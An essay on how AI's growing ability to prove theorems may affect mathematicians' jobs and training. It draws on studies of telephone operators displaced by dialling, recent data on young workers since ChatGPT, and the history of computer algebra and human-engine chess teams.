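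Mechanical switching let callers connect themselves. Each turn of a dial sent electrical pulses that moved a series of selectors at the exchange until the two telephones were connected. AT&T wanted the machines mainly because manual switching became harder as the network grew. The 10,001st subscriber, for example, added 10,000 possible connections. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover took a few minutes.

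The table gives the number of operators in the United States.

| Year | Operators at telephone companies | Operators at other employers | Young white American-born women, as a share of telephone company operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 2,400 | 72% |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 5,700 | 69% |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 23,000 | 59% |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 41,000 | 28% |

By 1940, 60% of the telephones in AT&T's network had dials. The total number of operators had fallen by only about 5% since 1930 and was well above its 1920 level. But the number of young white American-born women in the telephone companies' operating rooms fell from about 108,000 to 42,000 in the 1930s, a loss that the total doesn't show. Callers still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and the companies gave that work mostly to older, more experienced women.

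### How the economists followed the operators

Feigenbaum and Gross needed to know when each city changed over and where its operators were ten years later. They took the dates from an AT&T document and some 26,000 pages of local newspapers, which printed the date when readers should start dialling. Their main analysis covers 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people in 1920, because cities that size usually changed over all at once. Of these, 261 had changed over by 1940.

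Similar cities often changed over at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, and Lowell, another manufacturing city ten miles away, in March 1939. What happened to an operator in Lowell before then gives some idea of what would have happened to one in Lawrence without the machine. National events such as the Depression affected both cities, so they can't easily explain a difference in what happened to the two women.

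Following the women was harder, because most of them changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of Daisy Fay from *The Great Gatsby*, whom a researcher would not find under that name in the 1930 census because by then she would be Daisy Buchanan. They solved the problem with FamilySearch, a website where people attach census records to their ancestors' pages, because they could use the links descendants had made between a woman's records from before and after her marriage.

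This gave Feigenbaum and Gross 16,253 operators to follow from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. Where they could, they compared each operator with working women of similar age and background who had lived in the same neighbourhood. They could follow only about one in six of the 1920 operators, and a woman with no descendants interested in genealogy was presumably easier to miss. They gave more weight to the kinds of women who were underrepresented, which should remove much of the bias but perhaps not all.

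### Operators who already had the job

Most operators would have left the switchboard within ten years anyway. The change to dialling lowered the chance that a woman was still an operator a decade later by about 8 percentage points, or roughly a third. For women over 25, who were more likely to have made a career of it, the drop was 12 to 14 points.

Women over 25 were also about 7 percentage points less likely to have any paid work. Among operators of all ages who were still working, the change raised the chance of ending up in a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points. These women worked in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than the ones they would have held without the machine. Earlier censuses did not ask about wages, so the 5% figure is based on the usual pay in each occupation in 1940 and misses any pay cut within an occupation.

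Some human computers had moved into programming, but hardly any operators moved into other jobs in the telephone industry. The change raised their chance of doing so by only about one percentage point. The new equipment needed technicians, but the companies gave those jobs mostly to men.

A government survey that Feigenbaum and Gross cite covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their positions, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had jobs elsewhere, including ten in shops and eight in offices. Many had been unemployed in between, and many now earned less.

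### The young women who came later

When a city changed over to mechanical switching, the number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50% to 80% almost immediately. But Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in the share of young women who had jobs. The next table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of working young white American-born women who held each kind of job.

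| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |

Entrants did much better than incumbents. The older entrants mostly found work that paid about as well. The younger ones more often worked as waiters, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2%.

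The employment result is also less precise than it sounds. The number of lost operator jobs equaled about 0.7% of the number of young women in these cities, working or not, and the estimated effect on employment has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points either way. The data therefore don't quite rule out that every lost job left one more young woman without work, though the growth in office and restaurant jobs makes this unlikely.

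Feigenbaum and Gross think that employers found new uses for young women whom the telephone company no longer hired. A doctor, for example, might now be able to hire a stenographer. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, which supports this explanation. They found no such pattern for waitresses, so it covers only part of the growth. Cheaper calls were not the reason, because AT&T usually raised its rates after a change. Dialling also saved businesses too little time to explain the growth, less than an hour and a half per telephone per year.

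Outcomes also depended on the local economy. In cities where the Depression was most severe, employment among young women did fall after the change. Young women also did worse in cities dominated by manufacturing, which mostly hired men.

### What carries over to expert work

Operators were mostly high-school graduates, and many left within a few years. Mathematicians train for about a decade before they get a permanent job, so they have far more to lose. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that the people with the most invested in an occupation and the least time to adjust suffer most. By that standard, a fifth-year doctoral student is more like a 30-year-old operator than a girl about to leave school, even though the student has not yet entered the profession.

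AT&T could dismiss its operators, but a university can seldom dismiss a tenured professor, so it saves money by hiring fewer new people. In mathematics, incumbents may therefore be safer than newcomers. Some incumbents also benefit from AI. Baker calls it a "fantastic tool" for someone at his career stage and has used it to prove new theorems and write software.

An operator in Lawrence could also move to a city that still had manual exchanges, and some did move away. Mathematicians have no such place to go, because the same AI models reached every department at about the same time. That will also make it hard for economists to measure AI's effect on mathematicians' jobs, because they can't compare departments with and without AI the way they could compare Lawrence with Lowell.

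AT&T's history suggests that universities may change slowly. The company took nearly a century to automate switching, and Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay partly to the many other activities that depended on operators. Universities similarly rely on proofs to train and promote people. That could give students a few more years, but an employer that is slow to reorganise can still freeze hiring at once.

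Young women who entered the workforce after the change did well because they found work elsewhere, but the occupation lost them. Mathematics would likewise lose talented students if they became engineers or doctors instead. They might be perfectly happy, and a study of their employment would find no harm.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

Drew Sutherland of MIT, who attended OpenAI's meeting in August, told The Washington Post that mathematicians might be "the canaries in the coal mine" for other fields. The best-known American study of AI and young workers, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses the same image. First released a year before its August 2026 update, the study examines records from ADP, a payroll company. The updated sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026.

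They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could take over or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew.

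The gap arose because employers hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, not because young workers left or lost those jobs more often than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the declines mainly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Basic pay hardly changed.

Earlier versions of the paper gave headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but those came from a different calculation that adjusted for events at particular firms. The simpler method gives a gap of 15% for July 2025, so the gap widened by four points in a year.

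Critics have offered other explanations, including the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied in February that rates do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Their August paper adds that jobs sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, so higher rates should have hurt the less exposed occupations more.

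Education is a more serious problem for the study. Jobs exposed to AI tend to require a degree, and the market for graduates may have weakened for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 points to 9. With a slightly different set of firms it falls to 6, which could be due to chance. They answer that AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so this adjustment may remove part of AI's effect.

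Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP payroll sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey, and those 2 points could be chance. The payroll sample's firms are larger than average, and it overrepresents exposed occupations. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so part of their later decline was a return to normal, though they have since fallen an estimated 17 points below their pre-pandemic level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap.

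The study supports the idea that employers adjust by not hiring beginners, but it gives only weak evidence about the size of AI's effect. It is even harder to apply to mathematicians. Most people finish a mathematics doctorate in their late twenties, and among workers aged 26 to 30 the gap in the main sample was about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. That result may not apply to new mathematics PhDs, because they lack the several years of experience that a 28-year-old in most occupations already has.

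The study is more relevant to mathematicians who leave universities. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), both members of MIT's mathematics department, point out in *Mathematics of the Future* that people with mathematics doctorates have always had excellent prospects outside academia. Many of them went into software, finance or data analysis, where AI can do much of a beginner's work. Former operators could turn to offices that wanted more typists, but a mathematician who gives up on a university career in 2027 may find that other employers are also hiring fewer beginners.

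### What young mathematicians expect

By August some doctoral students were alarmed. Coda Story quotes an essay in which Tasmin Chu, a student at Caltech, called language models "an existential threat to the mathematical community" the day after OpenAI released ten new results. In October three graduate students at MIT published a survey of their peers. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that 268 people from nearly 60 institutions answered, mostly graduate students and some postdocs, who hold temporary research jobs after the doctorate.

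| Topic | Gloomier answer | More hopeful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | About 70% said it had fallen | 9% said it had risen |
| Getting a tenured job | 76% expected it to be harder | 7% expected it to be easier |
| Motivation for research | 77% felt less motivated | 10% felt more motivated |
| Using AI for research | 55% disliked it | 31% liked it |

News reports overstated the first of these results. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) claims in its headline that AI has made 70% of graduate students think of quitting. The survey question was whether the probability of continuing in academic mathematics had "increased or decreased over the last couple of months". Someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% would give the same answer as someone whose chance fell to 10%. The question also doesn't separate people who no longer want an academic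 job from those who still want one but doubt they will get it.

Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% expected more difficulty, but they made this forecast when AI had barely begun to affect the job market. Students may have a good sense of the mood in their departments, but they do not decide how many posts a university will fund.

The way the survey spread probably made the answers gloomier. According to DeepTech, the three students first meant it only for their own department, as material for a letter about the problems AI was causing, but it then spread to other universities. People upset about AI have more reason to fill in the survey and pass it on than people who are content. Nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it. If it reached 1,000 people and those who did not answer had not changed their plans, the share whose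 chances had fallen would be about 19% instead of 70%.

The survey may understate how bad the mood was. It missed students who had already left, and it came out three weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The safest conclusion is that a substantial number of young mathematicians at many universities had become less confident over a few months. It is not known whether they are a majority or how many will leave.

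The respondents' spending is harder to dismiss as a passing mood. DeepTech reports that more than 60% of them pay for AI subscriptions with their own money, and about 17% pay $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT. More than half of those who use AI in their research dislike doing so. DeepTech attributes the spending mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

### Admissions, hiring and research money

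Leykekhman gives no reason for Dartmouth's decision not to take applications for graduate study in mathematics for 2027–28. It could reflect doubts about the purpose of a mathematics doctorate now, a shortage of money, or a plan to redesign the programme. The United States already had 159 institutions awarding mathematics doctorates in the early 1970s, so a pause at one would be weak evidence of a trend even if AI were the cause.

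Hiring figures will take longer. American universities advertise most of their mathematics posts in the autumn and make offers the following winter and spring. Departments had planned many of the posts advertised in 2026 before OpenAI's September announcement, so the first hiring season to fully reflect the autumn's results will end in 2028.

Money for research was already short in 2025, when AI was not yet solving well-known research problems and so could not have been the reason. That spring the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American mathematics, initially offered only about half its usual 2,000 graduate fellowships and later added 500. In the autumn Harvard sharply reduced doctoral places in its Faculty of Arts and Sciences because of financial pressure.

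Funding can greatly change the number of new mathematicians even when technology plays no part. Leykekhman gives the example of Cornell, which awarded 73 mathematics doctorates in the 1960s, 52 of them in the second half of the decade. Students who started soon after the 1958 fellowships became available would have finished around then. If funding cuts work the same way, those of 2025 will reduce the number of new doctorates around 2030, and people may blame AI for the drop.

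Comparing subjects could help separate the two causes. Suppose that by 2028 American universities advertise 30% fewer posts in pure mathematics and 20% fewer in experimental chemistry, where AI cannot yet do most of the laboratory work. Funding cuts affect both subjects, so AI might account for roughly the 10-point difference. A comparison with countries that have not cut research funding would also help. Neither comparison would be perfect. Chemistry, for example, depends more on expensive equipment and grants, whereas many mathematics students support themselves by teaching.

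Budget cuts and AI may also reinforce each other. A dean who has to cut ten posts may cut them from mathematics because AI can prove theorems. Without the budget cut, the dean would have had no reason to cut any. In that case, it makes little sense to ask how many of the ten posts were lost to AI alone.

Etingof and Gerovitch give reasons to expect that mathematics posts will last. Donors have endowed a noticeable share of them specifically for academic mathematics, and universities generally cannot spend that money on anything else. Teaching also changes slowly. Excellent lectures have been online for years, yet universities still employ people to teach in person. These are good arguments that mathematics departments will survive, but endowments and slow change mostly protect people who already have posts. An endowed chair whose holder is 45 may not become vacant for 25 years.

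### Where new experts would come from

A doctoral student usually starts with a small problem that the supervisor thinks is within reach. The University of Washington's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* describes struggling with such problems as the way people have always earned expertise in the mathematical sciences, and raises the concern that AI tools now remove that struggle.

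AI threatens both this training and the student's first paper, because a good model can usually solve any problem that a second-year student could. The Leiden Declaration, as quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *mathematicians raise the alarm of ai threats to profession as tech encroaches* (2026), warns that AI often harms students and early-career mathematicians most, and with them the long-term future of the subject.

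The damage would be slow to appear. In a hypothetical branch of mathematics with 700 experts who each work for 35 years, 20 retire and 20 join every year. If the number joining fell to ten a year, the branch would still have 650 experts after five years, and its conferences would look much the same. After ten years it would have 600. If universities then decided to train more people, the first of them would take about another decade to become experts, and by then the branch would have 500.

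No single department has much reason to prevent this. Each hires mostly people trained at other universities, so it can save money by admitting fewer students and still expect good job applicants. If every department does this, there will eventually be too few applicants for all of them. The telephone companies had a milder form of this problem, because they still needed experienced operators for difficult calls but had stopped hiring most of the beginners who would once have gained that experience. They could manage for a while with the women they had already trained.

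Etingof and Gerovitch think universities can change how they train and judge people. They want hiring committees and graduate programmes to rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work, and to stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. They also outline research groups in which students and staff think through problems together and check what AI produces. In an earlier guide for students, *Use of AI in mathematical research* (2026), Etingof proposed making the most of AI "in order to know more mathematics". By that standard, a student who gets a theorem from a model and learns nothing has wasted the tool, even if a journal accepts the paper.

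This answers much of the worry about beginner problems, because students can practise on solved problems and an examiner can check whether they understand the solutions with an hour of questions. It is less clear that solved problems can teach students to choose good new ones. Students may also find it hard to spend months on something they could look up, especially if they went into mathematics hoping to be the first to discover something.

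Oral examination works better for awarding degrees than for hiring. If 300 people applied for a post and three members of the department spent two hours with each, it would take 1,800 hours of staff time. A committee would have to draw up a shortlist first, and if papers no longer counted for much, it would probably rely on letters from people it knew. That would favour students with famous supervisors, whereas a strong paper used to help people from obscure universities get noticed.

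The reforms also have to happen in the right order, with hiring changing before training. A student who puts AI aside for a year to learn will probably publish less than one who does not, and will look worse to any committee that still counts papers. One department can change its examinations, but its graduates will apply for jobs at other universities. Unless those universities change how they hire, the students who trained most carefully may be the ones who fail to get a post.

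## Can mathematicians keep moving to work that machines cannot do?

A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 has to guess which skills will still be scarce in about 2031. This worries many mathematicians less than it might, because their profession has lost work to machines before and has always found something harder to do. Jordan Ellenberg wrote in his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong* that many calculations once considered research now seem no more creative than adding up long numbers, and that this had not put mathematicians out of work. If machines take over what mathematicians call research today, he wrote, "We'll reclassify that research as 'computation.'" He made an exception for machines that completely surpass the human mind.

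Understanding AI, which reproduces the passage, found that many mathematicians at the Philadelphia congress still held roughly this view. Yu Deng said there that AI would get stronger, "but then we'll redefine what are technical details". Dutykh makes the same argument from the history of human computers. When electronic machines took over arithmetic, applied mathematicians moved up to designing algorithms and proving that they converge, meaning that their answers can be made as close to the true value as one likes. He calls the crisis those machines caused a promotion, and expects AI to bring another.

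The argument has four premises:

- Machines have already taken over some of mathematicians' work.
- Mathematicians stopped counting that work as research and moved on to something harder.
- AI is a machine of the same kind.
- There will always be a higher level of work that people do better.

### What computer algebra took over

Computer algebra programs work with formulas instead of numbers. Given x², such a program can return x³/3, whose slope at every point is x². Finding functions like this is called integration, and calculus students learn a collection of tricks for it. In 1961 James Slagle of MIT wrote a program that solved nearly all of the 86 integrals he tried, most of them from MIT exams. By about 1970 Robert Risch had worked out a systematic procedure for determining whether a function built from powers, exponentials and logarithms has an integral of the same sort, and for finding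 the integral if it exists.

Some of the algebra that computers took over had been serious research. The French astronomer Charles-Eugène Delaunay spent about 20 years in the 19th century on a formula for the Moon's position, half of them checking it. In 1970 André Deprit and two colleagues at Boeing repeated the work by computer in about 20 hours. They found one mistake in Delaunay's algebra and two more that followed from it.

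Computers also took over some proofs. The squares of 1, 3, 3 and 1 add up to 20, which is also the number of ways to choose three people from six. A similar formula holds for groups of any size, and mathematicians used to prove such identities one at a time. In 1990 Doron Zeilberger published an algorithm that proves a very large class of them. To show that a sum has the same value for every n, the program searches for a second formula that lets it write the change in the sum from one n to the next as a sum of differences, such as (b − a) + (c − b) + (d − c). Everything cancels except d − a, so the original sum stays the same if a and d are both zero.

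The people who worked on identities responded much as Ellenberg describes. A routine identity was no longer worth a paper, so they used the programs to discover new ones, improved the algorithms or looked for explanations. The sum above has a simple explanation. If the six people are three women and three men, one of the possible choices includes no women, nine include one, nine include two and one includes all three. The program's proof is correct, but a reader could check every line without discovering this explanation.

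Computer algebra therefore supports both premises about the past. But the loss was small, because almost nobody was employed only to prove identities, and the people who proved them could use the new programs immediately.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved, with the help of a computer, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. The question had been open since 1852. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map, so that four colours are enough for any smaller one. They drew up a list of nearly 1,500 arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They also showed that if a map contains one of these arrangements, one can shrink it to a smaller map and use a four-colouring of that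 map to colour the original with four colours. The smallest map would therefore not need five colours after all, so no map does.

Appel and Haken did much of the work on the list of arrangements for the four colour theorem by hand. The computer went through the possible colourings around each arrangement, which took more than 1,000 hours in total. Nobody would have attempted this part on paper, so the computer did not replace anyone. Appel and Haken still had to find a way to prove the theorem, as earlier mathematicians had tried to do.

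Mathematicians still treated map colouring as mathematics after the computer proof. Many were disappointed that the proof did not explain why four colours suffice, and William Thurston thought the controversy came more from a wish to understand the result than from doubts about it. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues found a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, though it still needed a computer. In 1993 Robertson and two of these colleagues had also used the computer-proved theorem in harder work, a proof of one case of Hadwiger's conjecture, which is a far more general statement about colouring networks.

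Mathematicians have also survived upheavals that machines did not cause. *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, an essay by Jeremy Avigad, describes the bitter arguments that followed when abstract methods began to displace explicit calculation in the late 19th century. As late as 1964, Carl Ludwig Siegel feared that "senseless abstraction" would kill mathematics before the end of the century. Mathematics survived, though the kind he loved did lose ground. But the people who gained from abstraction were also mathematicians, so universities still had mathematicians to hire.

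### Whether mathematicians want the promotion

Nilima Nigam, an applied mathematician, criticised the comparison with calculators in "On analogies, parallels and thought experiments", published on the Proofs and Prompts blog in September 2026. In Dutykh's summary, Nigam objects that calculators took over tasks that had no value when people did them by hand, while AI takes over the parts of the work that mathematicians value most. Dutykh replies that Langley's human computers would have seen value in their calculations, because calculating was their profession, and that they moved up anyway.

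This reply uses "value" in a different sense. A Langley computer may have enjoyed her work, but she also valued it because it paid far better than teaching, and another job could have paid as well. A higher salary can't replace the enjoyment a mathematician gets from finding proofs. Avigad writes in his essay that the people he talks to seem to worry less about their jobs than about losing the moments when they get absorbed in a problem, in the shower or in a queue for coffee. It is hard to keep struggling with a question when ChatGPT can answer it in seconds.

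Nigam's objection also matters for jobs. People with mathematics doctorates often earn much more outside universities, so those who stay presumably accept lower pay partly because they enjoy research. If AI takes over the enjoyable part, universities will have to pay more or hire people who like different work, such as explaining proofs. Deng expects the joy of studying mathematics to survive. It may survive for people who enjoy learning an idea as much as finding it, but they may not be the people who now get the jobs.

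Dutykh has a better argument for his own field, applied mathematics. Pure mathematicians organise their careers around great conjectures, which Hugo Duminil-Copin compares to lighthouses, so they lose their direction when AI proves one. Applied mathematicians get their problems from people outside mathematics who need to predict the weather or design a ship. If AI solves one, the person who asked is better off and will soon ask something else. This gives applied mathematicians a steady supply of questions, but Dutykh observes that most people who do applied mathematics are called engineers, actuaries, meteorologists or data scientists. These people could take the next question to an AI system themselves.

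Dutykh agrees with Nigam that mathematicians have to manage the change deliberately. If moving up happened automatically, they would not need to.

### Who supplies the method

Risch's procedure, Zeilberger's algorithm, and Appel and Haken's program all left people with higher-level work because a mathematician had to find each method before a machine could run it. Whenever machines took over a procedure, mathematicians could move on to problems that had no procedure yet.

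With AI, mathematicians may not be able to keep moving to work that machines cannot do. *Slow Maths* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that mathematicians first asked ChatGPT to check a bibliography or proofread a calculation. Within a few months, they could ask it to do the calculation, and then to work out which calculation to do. Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, calls the use of AI "doping".

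Deng's plan depends on a boundary between ideas and technical details, but some mathematicians no longer observe such a boundary. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, sees no good reason to let a machine prove "Lemma 3.2" but not "Theorem A". For now, Idrissi still has higher-level work to do because the models need a lot of supervision. When one of them produces a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find mistakes in it and then reads it critically himself.

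Older machines occasionally did more than routine calculation. In 1996 a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory searched for about eight days and proved the Robbins conjecture, a statement about the algebra of logic. People had failed to prove it for some sixty years, and McCune had not told the program how the proof would go. But the program could only combine equations, so it was useless for most of mathematics, and a number theorist could ignore it. The models of 2026 work on number theory, geometry and probability.

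Bumpus (2026), in *Thinking Hard Above AI*, groups AI with earlier technologies, adopting an argument by Henry Farrell and three colleagues that language models are a cultural and social technology and not intelligent agents. On this view, they have more in common with writing and printing than with a coworker. Even if that is right, mathematicians' jobs may not be safe, because the printing press was not an agent either and it still displaced skilled workers. Mordecki (2026), in *Hostages*, recalls that scribes were very learned for their time and understood the books they copied. Within a few decades of Gutenberg's invention, printing had replaced copying as the main way to spread knowledge, and the scribes' trade began to disappear.

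A mathematician's job depends on how much of the work still needs a person. A system that finds methods in many fields leaves less work for people than one that only carries them out, whether or not we consider it intelligent. Litt, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), thought it very likely that this technology was "bigger than the computer". He wrote that in the spring, months before AI solved its first Millennium Prize Problem.

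### Limits that did not last

The last premise is that people will always keep a level of their own, and those who hold it usually suggest what that level is. In Philadelphia, several mathematicians told Understanding AI that AI would not be good at building theories, which means inventing new definitions and frameworks. Jacob Tsimerman was sceptical. He recalled that people had first said a machine might talk but would never do mathematics, and then that it might do contest problems but never research.

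Both sides are extrapolating. The optimists draw on decades in which computers improved and mathematicians kept finding new work. Tsimerman draws on only a few years, but his evidence concerns AI itself. Neither record proves anything about theory-building. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI thought in the summer that the evidence was consistent with either a ceiling on AI's originality or continued progress. Since then AI has solved much harder problems, though it could do that without being good at inventing theories. Mordecki wrote in November that new theories and essentially new problems did not yet seem within AI's reach, but that this was "probably a matter of time".

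The speed of change matters even if machines eventually reach some limit. Chess programs first entered human tournaments in 1967 and beat the world champion thirty years later. Avigad (2026) writes in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that AI went from almost no ability to prove anything to research-level proofs in less than four years. He wrote that in March, after the first round of the First Proof test, in which the best system solved six of ten research problems. In January he was still telling audiences that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics, an opinion he lists under "Ancient History" in *The Future of Mathematics*, his slides for a talk in November.

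In a blog post at the end of August, Duminil-Copin used as his main example a conjecture about percolation, the study of how liquid spreads through a random porous material. The conjecture was that no endless connected path exists yet at the exact density where one is about to form. He wrote that it was only a matter of time before AI proved this too. Dutykh reports that three days after the post, Claude produced a proof, with formal verification in Lean.

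Formal verification is a good test of whether people can move to new work, because computers created it. In one project, an AI system finished the work about two years after people began it. In early 2024 the student Sidharth Hariharan and the Fields medallist Maryna Viazovska set out to translate one of Viazovska's theorems, on the densest way to pack equal balls in eight dimensions, into Lean. They wrote a detailed plan, other young mathematicians joined, and in July 2025 they opened the project to volunteers. Early in 2026 they learned that a company called Math Inc., which had contributed the previous November and then gone quiet, had used its AI system Gauss to finish the whole proof. Gauss then did the 24-dimensional version without further help from the team.

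The volunteers lost only part of what they were working for. Avigad explains that nobody had doubted the theorem, so the finished code was worth little in itself. The team wanted to understand the proof better and to build a library that other people could use. Gauss's code was long and narrow in scope, and Math Inc. agreed to help revise it. That agreement is hopeful for the library, but Hariharan had also been building a reputation for being able to do this kind of work.

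Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, argues that universities should not try to stay just ahead of the machines by rewarding theory-building, good questions and exposition, where AI is arguably still weaker. Universities adapt much more slowly than the models improve. A doctorate takes about five years, longer than AI took to get from laughable answers to research. Litt would rather plan for AI that is better at everything. If it turns out to have a lasting weakness, universities can adjust later.

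### Chess teams of people and engines

People might still be useful as partners after machines overtake them. Chess players have tried this the longest. In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played six games against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with both men allowed to consult a computer during play. They drew 3–3, whereas Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Equal access to a machine seems to have removed most of his advantage.

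An online chess tournament in 2005 let people and programs enter in any combination. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. They were good at running several programs and judging which to trust in a given position. Kasparov concluded that a good process for working with the machines mattered more than strength at chess. So eight years after Deep Blue beat him, people could still improve on an engine's play, but they no longer had to be great players to do it.

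Evidence from later years is thinner. In a 2014 tournament, mixed teams won 53 games and engines on their own won 42. These totals depend on how many teams and engines took part, though people often cite them as proof that the partnership lasted. In *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), Kontorovich recalls, without giving figures, that computers soon became so strong that a team tended to lose whenever its human overruled the engine. He thinks this is why such tournaments have become rare.

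Correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose each move and may use engines, still has a world championship. The great majority of games in recent finals have been draws. We would expect this if everyone's engine is nearly perfect and people can add little, though it could also mean that careful players take few risks.

The chess record suggests that a person can improve on a machine's play for perhaps a decade after the machine becomes the better player, but not by much after that. The period could be shorter in mathematics if everything else is moving faster there. However, the rules of chess fix the goal, while a mathematician can drop a question halfway through and ask a better one. Chess teams therefore show how joint problem solving changes as machines improve, but they are very little help in deciding who should choose the problems.

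### Teaching, if AI needs no partner

Koberda and Kontorovich assume that AI alone can solve any problem that a person and AI can solve together, and call this the "Solved Axiom". They also assume that AI is better than any person at explaining mathematics and at seeing where research should go next. Neither believes that this is true today. They assume this worst case so that their conclusions will hold however good AI becomes.

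They still expect universities to hire mathematicians. They argue that people who can think deeply have richer lives, that pure mathematics is one of the best ways to learn to think deeply, and that most people would rather learn from other people than from a screen. They conclude that some students will pay to study mathematics with human experts, so universities will employ those experts and somebody will have to train their successors.

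Kontorovich's main evidence about screens is the pandemic, when schools taught millions of children by video and most of them hated it. He also mentions that online courses with huge enrolments failed. Both suggest that people like to learn in company, but neither shows that the teacher has to be a research mathematician. A university could put twenty students in a room with an excellent AI tutor and a friendly supervisor who keeps the discussion going. Koberda raises a further doubt, that a good enough AI might make students feel better understood than most people do.

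The step from deep thinking to mathematics is weaker still. Kontorovich's example is Abraham Lincoln, who wanted to know what it meant to demonstrate something and studied Euclid's geometry until he could prove every proposition in six of the books. Lincoln did this at his father's house with a book. Koberda asks why people would not find a more pleasant way to train their minds once AI has solved mathematics, and Kontorovich answers only that mathematics is one good way among several.

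Even if every step is sound, the argument shows only that there will be some mathematicians, not how many. In March Avigad gave a more practical account of why universities employ them. Some students major in mathematics, but the bigger reason is that mathematicians teach courses for engineering, business and computer science. Engineers take these courses because they need the methods, and they might stop if AI applies them instead. Mordecki asks whether a professional with an AI assistant could know enough to spot a wrong result without ever learning the rules of differentiation.

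Suppose a ten-person mathematics department teaches 40 courses, 30 of them for other departments. If those departments drop the 30 courses, two or three people can teach the other ten, however much their students love mathematics. People need to learn in the company of others, but much of the money that pays mathematics teachers currently comes from students who take the courses for other reasons.

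If some universities close their mathematics departments, Kontorovich expects the market to correct the mistake, because universities that keep theirs will do better and the others will notice. Koberda worries that this could take decades, by which time the people who could rebuild a department might be gone. Universities have at least considered similar steps. Koberda cites a report that the University of Chicago discussed replacing much of its foreign-language teaching with ChatGPT, though it seems not to have gone ahead.

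### Understanding and choosing questions

Kontorovich believes that mathematics has value only when it is in somebody's head. He compares a database of theorems that nobody reads with thousands of moving stories that nobody reads, and asks who would pay the electricity bill. Koberda is surely right that another AI system might use the unread theorems to develop technology that helps people. A patient can benefit from a scanner without understanding the mathematics behind it, and if AI can solve everything, nobody else has to understand that mathematics either.

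People may still want to understand mathematics for themselves. Kontorovich tells his students that using AI for homework is like driving a forklift into a gym and having it lift the weights. A forklift is useful for moving heavy pallets, but people get stronger only by lifting weights themselves. The comparison explains why AI can't take understanding away from people, but it is less encouraging about pay, because people who lift weights for their own benefit pay the gym. The jobs in a gym go to trainers, whose counterparts in mathematics are teachers.

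Shalit (2026), in *What's not new*, doubts that outsiders ever paid for the understanding of pure mathematics. He writes that even some of the most celebrated results matter only to a handful of other mathematicians, and that he had his own existential crisis about this decades ago. If he is right, there was never much public demand for understanding that AI could destroy, though AI has made the lack of demand harder to ignore.

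The wish to understand could also weaken. In Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral fellow in India, says he enjoys working out an idea himself even if it is already known, and enjoys it more when the idea seems new. He fears a future in which brilliant results pile up while fewer people have the motivation or ability to understand them. Under the Solved Axiom, he could still enjoy working out known ideas but would seldom have one that seemed new.

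Litt imagines a library of all proofs to argue that curiosity would survive. Its visitors ask about the Riemann hypothesis, the Hodge conjecture and their own obsessions, and they keep working until they understand the answers. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been available since November, so mathematicians can already do this with one of Litt's examples.

Litt adds that proving theorems was never the goal, because a computer could in principle list every statement in alphabetical order and try every possible proof. This would be hopeless in practice, since 50 symbols can form about 10^170 strings of 100 symbols, and nearly all of them are nonsense or dull. Picking out the few statements worth asking about has always been a large part of a mathematician's skill.

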